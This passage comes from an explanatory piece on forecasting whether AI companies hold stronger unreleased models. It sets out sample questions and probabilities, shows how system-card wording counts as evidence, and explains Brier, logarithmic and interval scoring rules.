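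| Will Anthropic put on general sale a model that scores at least 5 ECI points above Claude Fable 5.2? | 30 June 2027 | Epoch AI's published scores | 65% |
| Will OpenAI put on general sale a model whose pretraining loss is no higher than that of the unreleased model on its November chart? | 30 June 2027 | OpenAI's figures on the same test text; void if it publishes none | 70% |
| Will Google confirm that on 5 December 2026 its staff were using an unannounced general-purpose model better than any it sold? | 31 December 2027 | A statement by Google, or an outside assessment that Google approved | 14% |

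Anthropic's published curves already include a stronger model from November, so the main risks to the 80% estimate are a late report and a major launch just before the coverage date. The five-point question is harder because the only lead Anthropic had previously disclosed in a Risk Report was 1.5 points, but its pause on releases gives its internal models' lead time to grow.

The Google forecast is low mainly because Google is unlikely to confirm such a model soon, even if it exists. An outsider might think it 70% likely that the model exists and 20% likely that Google would confirm it within about a year if it did, which gives a forecast of 14%. Forecasts about undisclosed models nearly always depend on whether the developer will disclose them, and a forecaster who forgets this will keep losing points for beliefs that may well be true.

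While waiting, forecasters can watch how companies qualify their claims. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had "evaluated" on cybersecurity tasks. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September, it claimed the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had "released". Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 by then, and the narrower verb would fit if it had tested something stronger. But the change could equally reflect a different writer's habit, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems generous. New system cards may also contain figures, since the one for Opus 5 has a section on how scores on Anthropic's index have changed over time.

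### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. This is because, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

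For the August question, where a lower score is better, the forecast of 94% scores 0.004, the starting 75% scores 0.06, and the 65% from the reader who overrated silence scores 0.12. The reader who counted one source five times and reached 99.6% scores best, because a single outcome can't show overconfidence when the forecast favored the correct answer. Over many comparable cases, a constant forecast of 94% scores better than a constant 75% only if the stronger model exists in more than about 84% of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

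The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes false certainty more severely than the Brier score does. If Anthropic had not had a stronger model, the 94% forecast would have scored 2.8 and the 99.6% forecast 5.5, while their Brier scores would have been much the same, at 0.88 and 0.99.

Scoring a range requires a different rule. For an 80% range, which the forecaster expects to contain the answer four times in five, a standard penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the answer's distance outside it. If the outsider had offered 3.5 to 8 points as an 80% range, the width would have added 4.5 to the penalty and the two-point miss would have added 20, for a total of 24.5. The penalty for a range from 0 to 8 points would have been 8.
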